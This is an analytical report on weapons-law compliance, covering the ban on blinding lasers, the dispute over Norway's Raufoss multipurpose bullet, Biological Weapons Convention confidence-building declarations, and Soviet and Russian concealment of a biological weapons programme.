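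The campaign is still the best-supported cause of the change in policy. American military lawyers had defended blinding lasers since 1988, and the Pentagon reversed itself between a damaging report in May and a conference in September at which it would have been almost alone. Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage and the ICRC's contacts with prompting the Pentagon's study. She was one of the campaigners, and Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* also connects the study with the sending of experimental lasers to Somalia in January. But the order of events fits her account. The weapon also had few supporters in the military, which made it easier to give up.

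The Army's 1994 legal review of the LCMS unintentionally helped the weapon's opponents. Human Rights Watch obtained the review through a freedom of information request, according to Laser Focus World, and cited it to show that the LCMS could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. The Army had a duty to review the weapon, and a separate law let opponents read the review.

The protocol has large gaps. It bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their production, because four states objected that a production ban would need verification. It does not cover blindness caused incidentally by lasers used against optical equipment. Austria proposed that parties consult one another about compliance, but the negotiators ran out of time for it. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes since the ban but appeared to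 be modifying some of the old lasers, including the LCMS, into "dazzlers" that could still blind.

### The Raufoss bullet

The dispute over the Norwegian bullet arose from a ban more than a century old. In 1868, at St Petersburg, European governments and a few others agreed not to use against one another any projectile lighter than 400 grams that was explosive or carried an inflammable charge. They wanted to stop bullets from exploding inside people.

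The 12.7 mm multipurpose round, developed at Raufoss in Norway by the company now called Nammo, weighs 43 grams and contains both explosive and incendiary material. The 1868 text, read literally, forbids it. According to Parks, who defended the round in *Small Arms Review* in 2006, an incendiary charge in the nose ignites when the bullet strikes a hard surface such as an aircraft's skin. The hot gases light a second incendiary charge and then the explosive, which breaks the bullet into burning fragments inside the target. He argues that this sequence takes long enough that a bullet hitting a person will almost certainly have left the body before it bursts.

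A US Navy safety board approved the round in 1985. The American legal reviews that Parks cites are his own, from 1998 and 2000. If no lawyer examined the round before then, legal review came far too late to influence the design.

In December 1998 an ICRC representative told Parks and a State Department official that the bullet had exploded in the ICRC's tests, which used blocks of glycerine soap as a substitute for flesh. Parks objected that the blocks were 50 cm long, while an average man is about 30 cm thick. He also objected that the ICRC had fired at full speed from 100 metres, although armies use the round mainly at 500 to 1,500 metres. He added that soap keeps the shape of the cavity a bullet opens only briefly in muscle, which makes the wound look larger than it would be. His account is openly hostile to the ICRC, but his complaints are specific enough for other specialists to check.

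Experts from the four countries that made the ammunition (Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States) demanded new tests, which took place at Thun in Switzerland in September 1999 but settled little. Parks reports that no bullet exploded at the reduced speeds that simulated a 500-metre shot. But according to the official Swiss report, the explosive may have burned late in six of eighteen shots and early in two shots at full speed. According to Parks, the ICRC's report to governments, *Ensuring respect for the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration* (2001), stated that half the bullets fired across both sets of tests had exploded. In 2004 Norway's defence research institute concluded that the Swiss had mistaken gas from the nose charge for the main explosive.

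Better tests could not have ended the argument, because the two sides were applying different rules. The government experts held that a bullet is illegal if its makers *designed* it to explode when it hits a body. According to Parks, the ICRC held that any chance of a single bullet exploding inside a person was enough to make that type of bullet illegal. Two shots that exploded would therefore make the round illegal under the ICRC's rule but would count as a defect under the governments' rule.

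Norway's justification also depended on a limit that its best-known customer, the United States, did not accept. Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, and the Norwegian government said that the round was for use against equipment. But Norway exported the ammunition, and its customers decided what to shoot at. Parks says plainly that neither law nor doctrine stops American forces from deliberately firing it at people.

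The ICRC took its objection to the convention's next review conference, in December 2001. The conference's declaration, included in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), notes the ICRC's report and invites states to "take any appropriate action". On the last day, Norway's delegate stated that the ammunition fully complied with international law, and Parks records that no government disagreed. *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Maresca, 2002), an ICRC lawyer's account, mentions the bullets only briefly, among subjects that delegates mostly discussed informally.

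Four members of Norway's parliament, the Stortinget, then proposed a temporary halt to the exports. They cited reports that soldiers had used the round against people in Iraq and Afghanistan, and tests suggesting that body armour made the wounds worse. In October 2004 the parliament's foreign affairs committee recommended rejecting the proposal. The majority accepted the defence institute's findings and trusted the existing export controls. Members from two parties dissented and asked for new, independent tests.

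None of this visibly changed the bullet. The makers had replaced its original explosive with a less sensitive one in 1997, before the ICRC objected, so the public argument did not cause that improvement. By 2006 more than two dozen countries held the round, according to Parks. Nammo advertises it as "combat proven" on its current product page, *12.7mm x 99 MultiPurpose (.50 cal)*. The ICRC has since stated a narrower rule in its study of customary law. *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) limits the prohibition to the use against people of bullets that explode in the body, which leaves armies free to fire them at vehicles and aircraft.

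The campaign against blinding lasers, which no treaty then mentioned, thus achieved more than the written ban on exploding bullets. By the time of the Vienna conference, the lasers' opponents had the support of 25 governments and dozens of American legislators, and few armies would have lost much by giving up the weapon. The bullet was accurate and already in service, and the countries that made it supplied the experts who judged the tests.

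### Reviews that worked quietly

The disputes happened partly because both weapons had passed legal review. Weapon ideas that lawyers reject early leave little record, so these two cases cannot show how often reviews stop weapons. The cases also overlap, because Parks prepared the laser memorandum, reviewed the bullet and led the American delegation that defended it.

There is little published evidence of a review changing a weapon on its own. The clearest example is the Belgian commission's advice on safe firing distances for less-lethal projectiles, but that review led to guidance for users rather than a design change, and the ministry is the only source for it. The early warnings that Dutch officials give to units may amount to rejections, but the officials described a general practice without naming a weapon or showing how a design changed.

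Such effects are hard to identify in the British and Norwegian cases. Doswald-Beck notes that Britain fitted a "Laser Dazzle Sight" to warships in the early 1980s and later discontinued it. She gives no reason, though legal advice may have contributed. Norway's 1997 change of explosive is the kind of alteration a careful reviewer might request, but Parks attributes it only to the old filling's sensitivity. Sweden's diplomats pressed for a laser ban abroad, but that does not show what Sweden's own reviewers rejected.

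Famous cases may well be unrepresentative, but that only leaves it uncertain how often legal reviews stop or change a weapon. Some probably do so without publicity, especially when a weapon is plainly illegal or a project is new enough to change cheaply. The lasers and the bullet were harder cases because the law was disputed and a military customer was already committed, and the lawyers approved the weapons. Ministries could help settle the question by publishing how many requests their units withdrew or altered each year after legal advice, without naming any weapons.

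## Biological weapons declarations: what states are asked and how many answer

Unlike an Article 36 review, a declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention goes to every other party. Each can compare it with what it knows from scientific papers, satellites or spies, which should make declarations hard to fake. But in 2024 about two in five parties did not send one, and few of the officials who compile declarations regularly read those of other states.

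### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. By September 2025 it had 189 parties, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Article I forbids parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring or keeping biological weapons. Other articles require them to destroy any they have, not to help anyone else get them, and to enforce the ban at home.

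Under what specialists call the general purpose criterion, a state may hold a germ, a toxin or a piece of equipment only for a permitted purpose, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The same culture of anthrax bacteria can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. Richard Guthrie, who reports daily on the convention's meetings, notes in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that the criterion keeps the ban current because it covers even germs that nobody has discovered yet. The criterion also means that an inspector who found the anthrax culture would still have to work out what it was for.

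The convention has no inspectors. Its Implementation Support Unit, an office of four posts inside the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, organises meetings and collects paperwork. In 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, which spent years negotiating a protocol to the convention that would add binding checks. One draft would have obliged each state to declare its biodefence facilities every year, although much of the wording of that requirement was still in square brackets, which mark disputed text.

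In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The group could act only by consensus, so its work stopped. Guthrie recalled in a CBW Events (2025) report that some delegates had wanted to carry on without consensus. The review conference that opened that November ended a year later without a final declaration.

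A government that suspects another of cheating therefore has two routes. Under Article V it can consult the other state, directly or through a meeting of the parties. All parties have promised to cooperate in solving such problems, but the article does not oblige the suspected state to open its laboratories to inspection. Under Article VI the government can complain to the UN Security Council, and every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The complaint should include all possible evidence, but a government may want an investigation because it lacks evidence. The Council's five permanent members, all parties to the convention, can veto an investigation of themselves or their allies.

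### What the forms cover

At the Second Review Conference in 1986, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed on confidence-building measures, a yearly exchange of information meant to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts from 39 states drew up the first forms in 1987. At the Third Review Conference in 1991, the parties expanded the forms to cover biodefence programmes, legislation, past weapons work and vaccine plants. In 2011 they deleted Form D, on contacts between scientists, and made small changes to the others. They have not changed the forms since. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) describes this history in detail.

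| Form | What the state reports |
|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with very high safety standards, including their names, locations and a general description of their work |
| A, part 2 | National biodefence research programmes |
| B | Outbreaks of disease, or similar events caused by toxins, that depart from the normal pattern |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research and promotes peaceful use of the results |
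| E | Laws, regulations and other measures |
| F | Past research programmes, offensive or defensive |
| G | Vaccine production facilities |

Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. On a cover sheet, a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form.

The declarations ask states almost entirely for facts rather than reasons. A state comes closest to giving reasons in part 2 of Form A, where it describes the objectives of its biodefence programmes. Because the ban on biological weapons depends on purpose, even an accurate declaration can leave open the most important question, which is what the work is for.

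The facts that states declare have become less useful, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), an interview study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. Interviewees pointed out that scientists can do much high-consequence research outside the most secure laboratories, and that modern methods need far less space and material than the programmes of the 1980s. Outbreak reports and scientific papers also now appear online long before states submit their yearly returns. Some interviewees wanted states to describe their research programmes and how they apply their laws, instead of submitting lists. This would bring the forms closer to an explanation but make them harder to complete, and interviewees warned repeatedly that extra work could reduce the number of returns.

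### Whether states owe a return

The parties originally called the CBMs "politically binding" and have disagreed ever since about what that means. Some governments hold that states are still committed to submitting returns. They argue that because the review conferences adopted the CBMs by consensus, the CBMs have the same standing as other conference decisions, such as the one that sets each state's annual contribution. Others argue that returns are voluntary because the treaty does not mention CBMs. Shearer and colleagues found substantial support for both views, including among national delegations.

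The official wording leaves unclear whether states must submit returns. The 1986 text states that parties "are to implement" the measures, but "on the basis of mutual co-operation". Later conferences urged or called on states to take part. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that delegations debated the question again in August 2025, and that several supported settling it by making returns mandatory.

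This ambiguity makes refusal easy. A government that sends nothing may be neglecting a duty it accepts or denying that it has one. It does not have to say which, and it faces no penalty either way. Until 2006 UN officials had no explicit authority even to send reminders. The support unit now sends a notice three months before the deadline and advises in *How to submit* that a late return is much better than none.

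### How many states answer

In 2021, 92 parties, just over half, sent a return. Fewer than half had done so in any earlier year. The total reached 106 in 2023 and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By 12 September 2025, the support unit had received 108 returns for that year and expected the final count to exceed the 2024 record.

Counts for the same year can differ. Shearer and colleagues count 104 returns for 2023 rather than 106. They left out second versions from Belgium and the United States, which had each submitted a public and a restricted version, and from Canada and Tajikistan, which had each submitted in two languages. Removing four duplicates would not by itself explain a gap of two, so the date of the count probably matters as well. The 2023 total was 100 on 30 November, according to a BWPP (2023) report, and returns can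 arrive after that.

Only 31 of those 104 returns were public. Every party can read every return on a password-protected site, but outsiders see only the returns that states choose to make public. In August 2025 about 35 percent of that year's returns were public. Interviewees questioned the secrecy, since many states disclose similar or more sensitive information to other international bodies. Some suspected that certain governments had restricted their first return years ago and never reconsidered.

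Training seems to explain much of the recent rise. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told delegates in August 2025 that the unit had run 55 training events since 2022, with participants from 145 parties. An automatic transcript of his briefing appears in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Between 2020 and August 2025, the number of parties that had never submitted a return fell from 62 to 35, and the number of returns that arrived on time rose from 39 to 67. If many of the silent states began to submit returns once they were trained, their earlier silence was probably not concealment. Bhutan, which submitted a return every year from 2017 to 2021, told the same session that the main obstacle was resources rather than political will.

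A state's failure to submit a declaration is hard to interpret. The support unit's table for 2017 to 2021 is blank in all five years for Andorra, Barbados, Fiji and North Korea. Many honest states have lacked the staff to answer, so a government with something to hide can stay silent without standing out.

Submitting a declaration does not prove good conduct, as the false Soviet declarations showed. American declarations also omitted some biodefence projects that journalists exposed in 2001. Training can get more states to submit declarations, but it does not stop a government from submitting false ones.

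### Why states skip the forms, and who reads them

Shearer and colleagues held 37 interviews between May 2023 and January 2024 with 53 people from 24 countries. Thirty-eight of them worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The researchers promised not to attribute remarks to individuals. They sorted the interview material under 73 headings, such as the purpose of the CBMs or the obstacles to submitting them, and focused mainly on themes that came up in at least ten interviews.

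The sample favours states that already take part. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with regular submitters and only two with states that had rarely or never submitted. Eleven states declined to be interviewed. The study is therefore better evidence of why the forms are hard to complete than of why some governments never try. The support unit likewise reported in 2022 that states that did not submit had told it little about their reasons.

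To prepare a return, an official has to work out which laboratories count, across several ministries as well as universities and companies, and then find someone in each who will answer. Many of these officials have no legal power to demand the information, according to Feakes. The first return takes the most effort, because in later years a state can update the previous one. In a small foreign ministry, the same few people may also write the country's reports on health emergencies and on keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Several interviewees added that governments see little value in submitting returns, partly because so few other states do.

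Governments that read returns do so selectively. They may look up a neighbour, a state with similar research, a state they suspect of cheating or a potential partner for scientific cooperation. The support unit has no mandate to analyse the contents and publishes only statistics on participation. States can submit returns in any of the UN's six official languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year for translating them all, nearly half of the convention's annual budget. An online platform launched in 2024 offers automatic translation, but because it relies on outside software, it could translate only the public returns at launch.

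At a workshop in late 2024 the support unit polled the national officials responsible for the forms. About 60 answered.

| How often they read other states' returns | Share |
|---|---|
| Regularly | 7% |
| Sometimes | 34% |
| Hardly ever | 30% |
| Never | 29% |

These officials prepare returns as part of their job, and intelligence analysts elsewhere in their governments may read more of them. But if the people who know the forms best rarely read other countries' returns, the returns are unlikely to reassure many other people. In the same poll, 77 percent saw value in discussing returns collectively.

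A state that spots something odd in another state's declaration has no routine way to ask about it. Article V covers such questions, but a formal consultation can look like an accusation, and only a few delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they had raised queries with another state. Interviewees wanted a friendlier, less formal procedure than Article V, in which a state could ask for context without appearing to audit the declaration. The UN's human rights committees already offer a model.

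Shearer and colleagues judge that CBMs "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence that states are complying. They base this partly on earlier literature, and nobody has measured confidence before and after the forms were introduced. Their interviewees were somewhat more positive, generally thinking that CBMs contributed to their purpose but faced major barriers. They regarded returns as one source of information among several, and doubted that a state would volunteer anything incriminating or anything that others could not already find out. If they are right, this would limit what CBMs could achieve even if every state submitted them.

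### What a government learns from its own return

Completing the forms can still help the government that does it. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information gave them a better picture of their own laboratories, research and regulations. They said it also helped them find the right contacts in other agencies and exposed gaps in how they applied the convention. Guthrie writes in his August 2025 reports that compiling a return makes a government check whether it knows about all the relevant work under its control, and gets ministries that rarely discuss the convention to talk to one another.

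This benefit does not depend on anyone else reading the return, so it matters less that few people do. It also bears on conduct, because Article IV obliges states to prevent biological weapons work on their territory, and a ministry can hardly do that in a laboratory it doesn't know about. But the evidence comes from the officials who compile the returns, and it covers what they learned, not whether they then closed or secured any laboratories. Compiling a return also helps a careless government far more than one that is hiding a programme it already knows about.

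### Better forms or binding checks

Governments that want to strengthen the convention disagree about where to begin. The practical case for improving the CBMs first is that much of the work needs no consensus, since a state can publish its own return or help a neighbour write one at any time. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach in which a newcomer submits a single form in the first year and adds the rest later. Shearer and colleagues recommend reducing the effort for states and creating a team to analyse the returns, in the hope that more useful returns will attract more participants. Some states also favour voluntary exercises such as peer review, partly because these could test methods for a future verification system.

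Other delegations regard voluntary exercises as a distraction and would rather spend the time on verification. Some argue that no effective verification system can be voluntary. Even supporters of the CBMs accept that the forms contain too little detail to judge whether a state is complying. Feakes told delegates that the CBMs were never designed for that and were no substitute for verification. Several of Shearer's interviewees would make returns legally binding only as part of a package that included verification. A binding duty alone would probably produce more forms, but there would still be nobody to check them.

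Scholars cited by Shearer and colleagues argue that the poor results of the early CBMs strengthened the case for a verification protocol, and that the protocol's collapse returned attention to the CBMs. Advocates of verification have the better argument on cheating, because a dishonest state can lie on an improved form as easily as on the old one. Their difficulty is getting states to agree. In February 2026 the United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which cover possessing and destroying weapons. Many delegations objected, and some want verification to cover Article X too, which promises access to peaceful biotechnology and which importing states invoke against export controls. The United States has meanwhile encouraged countries to join an American-led initiative that would use AI to help monitor the convention, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health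 security threats*.

Since 2023 the parties have been negotiating over both approaches in a Working Group set up by the Ninth Review Conference in 2022. The group covers seven topics, including scientific advances and help for poorer states, and decides by consensus. In October 2025 its chair circulated the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The draft proposed more training and a network of experts to help states with their returns, and a review of the forms every five years. It also proposed a second group to develop verification measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", and to consider mandatory declarations. That group would normally have reported to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, so binding checks could be years away even if every delegation agreed. The chair has revised the text several times since.

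At their annual meeting in December 2025, the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025), and the meeting ended on the first of its three days. About a dozen delegations spoke about the impasse, and none explicitly backed Russia's position, according to a CBW Events (2025) report.

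The Working Group made more progress in 2026. By the end of its August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the report, including the whole section on CBMs, according to Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). A Peruvian diplomat brokered the CBM text by balancing possible new forms against voluntary measures. Russia had long pressed for states to declare their military biological work abroad, a proposal several of Shearer's interviewees considered politically motivated.

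Provisional agreement binds nobody if the rest of the report fails, and the remaining disputes are hard. The United States has questioned the references to legally binding measures. States that import biotechnology want to be able to challenge export restrictions, while exporters want to keep control of their licences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out these controls as deeply contested and questions whether the group has moved fast enough to finish on time. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

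The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual meeting, from 14 to 16 December, is due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, which must take place by the end of 2027. Guthrie expects that many states would be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks if the group fails to agree.

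## The Soviet Union and Russia: declarations that hid a weapons programme

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, the governments with special responsibilities for the treaty. From 1975, when the convention took effect, until 1991, it also ran a secret biological weapons programme. It deceived other governments each time it owed them an explanation, first in 1980, when the United States asked about an outbreak of anthrax, and then every year from 1987, when the confidence-building measures (CBMs) began.

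### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The first report abroad appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents. The same month, the CIA wrote that it had too little evidence to blame an illegal weapons store. After the newspaper printed more details in early 1980, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

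The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, and Moscow replied that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. This was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. On 24 March, in an article headed "A Germ of Lying", the news agency TASS accused Washington of spurring on the arms race and casting doubt on the convention.

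The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that outsiders could in principle check. Contaminated meat should cause mainly intestinal disease in people scattered wherever it was sold, while an airborne leak should cause chest disease in people who had been downwind at the same time. But the government refused to let investigators into Sverdlovsk, a restricted military area.

The meat story convinced at least one very well-qualified reader, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. The CIA had asked him to examine its evidence. American analysts thought that some victims had breathed in spores and that others had later eaten meat from contaminated cattle, because the deaths continued for nearly two months. Meselson pointed out that the reports, mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, contained no evidence of the intestinal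 disease that contaminated meat would have caused. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time also told him that he had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that later proved unsubstantiated.

Meselson kept trying to see the evidence for himself. His memorandum *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986) describes how he asked the head of the Pugwash Conferences, an international network of scientists working on arms control, to renew an earlier request for a visit. In April 1988 Soviet scientists came to the United States and presented their explanation that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, along with some autopsy data. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax,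 and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

He changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed and Russia let him in. On visits in June 1992 and August 1993, his team saw autopsy slides with the damage typical of inhaled anthrax and plotted where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The deaths had continued for so long because inhaled anthrax can take weeks to make people ill, as rediscovered research from the 1950s showed.

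This proved the Soviet explanation false fifteen years after the deaths, but did not show what the facility was for. Meselson's team estimated that the release was very small, so the facility could have been doing defensive research, which the convention allows. American intelligence analysts thought the release must have been far larger. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff at an anthrax production plant had failed to replace a filter.

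The Russian military did not accept even the proven part. In a 1998 newspaper interview, Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the defence ministry's department for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, said professionals laughed at the leak story. He had compared three explanations by computer, and sabotage meant to discredit the military institute scored best.

### What the declarations left out

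When the first CBM forms came into use in 1987, the Soviet Union had been hiding its weapons programme for years behind Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in 1973. The best published account of how other governments investigated the programme is *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on all the visits to the sites. It describes research institutes that worked on weapons while officially belonging to the civilian medical industry.

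The Soviet Union could easily complete the original forms without admitting any of this, because the forms did not cover biodefence or past weapons work until 1991. It never had to report the Sverdlovsk outbreak on a form either, because the outbreak happened long before the first return was due. It could also have listed one of Biopreparat's institutes as a secure laboratory and given its address without revealing that the work there was for weapons. The Soviet Union deceived readers of its returns mainly by omission, which in practice worked as well as its false claim about the meat.

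Kelly does not mention anyone finding a contradiction in the returns. Britain and the United States chose the first sites they visited because a defector knew those sites well and the two governments had recent intelligence about them. Kelly writes that, without clear Soviet statements, the visiting teams had to judge what officials told them against intelligence.

The returns were also of little use to the governments that received them. By the mid-1980s, before the first return was due, London and Washington already had a large body of intelligence suggesting an offensive programme, which was a better source than the forms. Most other governments had no such intelligence to compare the forms with.

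### What produced the admissions

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior research director at Biopreparat's Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Kelly writes that earlier intelligence had raised concerns, but that only Pasechnik's account got the attention of the most senior politicians. President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, directly. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council investigation.

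In 1990 Gorbachev invited American and British representatives to visit Biopreparat's facilities together. The two sides then negotiated at length over the number of sites, the time allowed at each, recording and vaccinations. Kelly regrets these talks because they gave the Soviet authorities time to clean the sites and prepare cover stories.

The visitors saw four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, their hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories, claiming that quarantine rules applied. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that suspicious equipment was for agricultural projects. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, later confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors before and during the visits. Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat,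 had been one of the hosts. He left for the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek.

Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, made the full admission. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak and believed that the military and the KGB had lied to him about it. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were correct and that a military accident had caused the deaths. He said so publicly in an interview that May. When another interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he began his answer with "First, nobody asked me about it."

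In the same interview, Yeltsin said that the official finding had blamed a dog for carrying the disease, but the KGB later admitted that military work was the cause. By his account, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told the defence minister to scrap the production facilities, and Yeltsin believed that this had happened. In fact the work had moved to another region. Wampler and Blanton describe a new facility at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, set up after the accident to make up for the lost production. Exposure of the accident led the military to stop production in the middle of a large city, but the programme continued elsewhere.

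The causes of Yeltsin's admission are hard to separate. Kelly credits the trilateral process with encouraging it. This was the programme of visits and talks that Russia agreed with Britain and the United States. But the three governments signed that agreement in September 1992, seven months after Yeltsin's conversation with Bush, so only the earlier visits and pressure could have encouraged the admission. In 1990, Soviet newspapers and magazines had also begun to demand an investigation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Kelly thinks the foreign inquiry could not have taken place in earlier times.

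The effect of Pasechnik's defection is easier to isolate. Britain and the United States had held serious intelligence for years without pressing the matter as hard as they did after he defected, and Gorbachev's invitation came within about a year of the defection. Yeltsin's rise to power probably explains why Russia went further than allowing visits. He had a personal grievance against the people who had hidden the programme, and he could blame it on a state that no longer existed.

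### The Russian declaration of 1992

In April 1992 Yeltsin promised by decree that Russia would obey the convention and that families of the Sverdlovsk dead would receive larger pensions. Wampler and Blanton wrote nine years later that the families had apparently never received the increased payments.

In its CBM return the same year, Russia used the new form on past programmes to acknowledge past offensive work. Its president had already told the Americans about that work.

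The declaration also left large gaps. Kelly blames the form for some of them, because it covers only research and development since 1946. He considers this too little for readers to judge how large a programme was, what it achieved, or whether the state had dismantled it. He argues that a state could give a complete account in confidence without helping others to copy the weapons. Britain and the United States tried this in April 1994, when they described their own former programmes privately to Russian officials. The Russians did not reciprocate, and the presentation they gave in Moscow that October fell well short of what the other two governments had expected.

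The form's weakness can't explain why Russia disclosed so little in private. Overall, Kelly judges that Russia was unwilling to account fully for either the Soviet programme or the activities it had inherited.

### The trilateral process and the military sites

In August 1992, after receiving more information from defectors, the British and American governments formally protested to Russia. This led to a joint statement on 14 September, in which Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed test facilities and dissolved the defence ministry department responsible for the programme. Russia agreed to clarify its declaration of past work and to accept visits to any *non-military* biological site at any time. The three governments also planned working groups on subjects such as converting laboratories to civilian use and exchanging scientists.

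Yeltsin had ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, and a commission of senior Russian academics met there that November. According to Kelly, the American and British observers asked the questions while its members watched. The commission then found nothing improper in the institute's current work.

Officials visited sites in all three countries, under the September statement and before it.

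| Date | Visitors | Sites | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Americans and British | Four Biopreparat institutes | Blocked rooms and implausible explanations |
| December 1991 | Soviets | Four American sites | Remains of the programme the United States gave up in 1969, which the Soviets presented as a mothballed capability |
| October 1993 | Americans and British | Pokrov and Berdsk | Signs of weapons-related activity since 1975 |
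| January 1994 | Americans and British | Omutninsk and Obolensk | Similar signs at Omutninsk; at Obolensk the team looked for evidence of dismantling |
| February 1994 | Russians | Two Pfizer sites and a US government animal disease centre | Remains from the 1940s at one Pfizer site |
| March 1994 | Russians | A vaccine company in Liverpool | The company showed that it did no prohibited work |

The rules limited what the visitors to Russia could learn. The visitors could choose only four sites, and at three of them the two sides disagreed about where the site ended. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors suspected, but the hosts used a legal definition of each site that excluded these neighbours. The Russians would open an adjoining site only if the visitors gave up another one.

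Moscow demanded return visits, and Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets, agreed to them only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly believes the American drug industry's anger over the visits contributed to the US rejection of the convention's verification protocol in 2001.

The talks broke down over the military sites. The armed forces ran the core of the Soviet programme, and Biopreparat was on its edge. Procedures for visiting military laboratories soon dominated the negotiations, and the working groups on other subjects produced no results. Russia's proposed rules for future visits would have limited each one to two days and required all sides to agree on its objectives in advance. The governments also disagreed about sites outside their own territories, including those in other former Soviet republics. Diplomats met once more in October 1995. The exchange ended in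 April 1996, when Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who did not reply.

American and British inspectors never got into the military laboratories, but the process confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites they saw. Kelly credits it with the destruction of some facilities and equipment at Obolensk. Berdsk and Omutninsk changed some of their work, but Kelly is unsure whether the visits were the only reason. He thinks the conversion at Obolensk was partly due to Russia's economic decline, which had left such institutes struggling financially. Many of Biopreparat's senior directors kept their jobs.

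### Accusations since the visits ended

The United States has continued to accuse Russia of breaking the convention. In 2005, the State Department charged that Moscow "continues to maintain an offensive [biological weapons] program" (Arms Control Today, 2005). The department cited Russia's reluctance to provide information about its past and current work, and the influential positions that former Soviet weapons officials still held. These complaints concern Russia's failure to explain its work, and don't by themselves prove that it was making weapons.

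The State Department's (2025) annual compliance report, published in April, still has an entry on Russia under the convention, as well as entries on China, North Korea and Iran. The Washington Times (2025) summarised it as a warning that Russian research raised compliance concerns.

Some independent evidence now comes from commercial satellites. In October 2024 the Washington Post published satellite images of construction at Sergiev Posad-6, a restricted military site near Moscow where Soviet scientists had studied viruses as weapons. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, construction began after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the Post counted ten new buildings totalling more than 250,000 square feet. The Geopost reports that experts told the Post at least four of them looked like laboratories with the highest level of safety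 protection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* treats the construction as a reason to demand more transparency.

Russia denies that it is developing weapons there. The site's head told the defence ministry's newspaper that the site was part of the country's "biological defense system". In June 2026 the ministry again alleged that Ukraine had violated the convention, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026).

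The images cannot show which account is true, because a laboratory built for defensive research needs the same containment as one built for weapons. They show the size and timing of the construction, while Russia's answer concerns its purpose.

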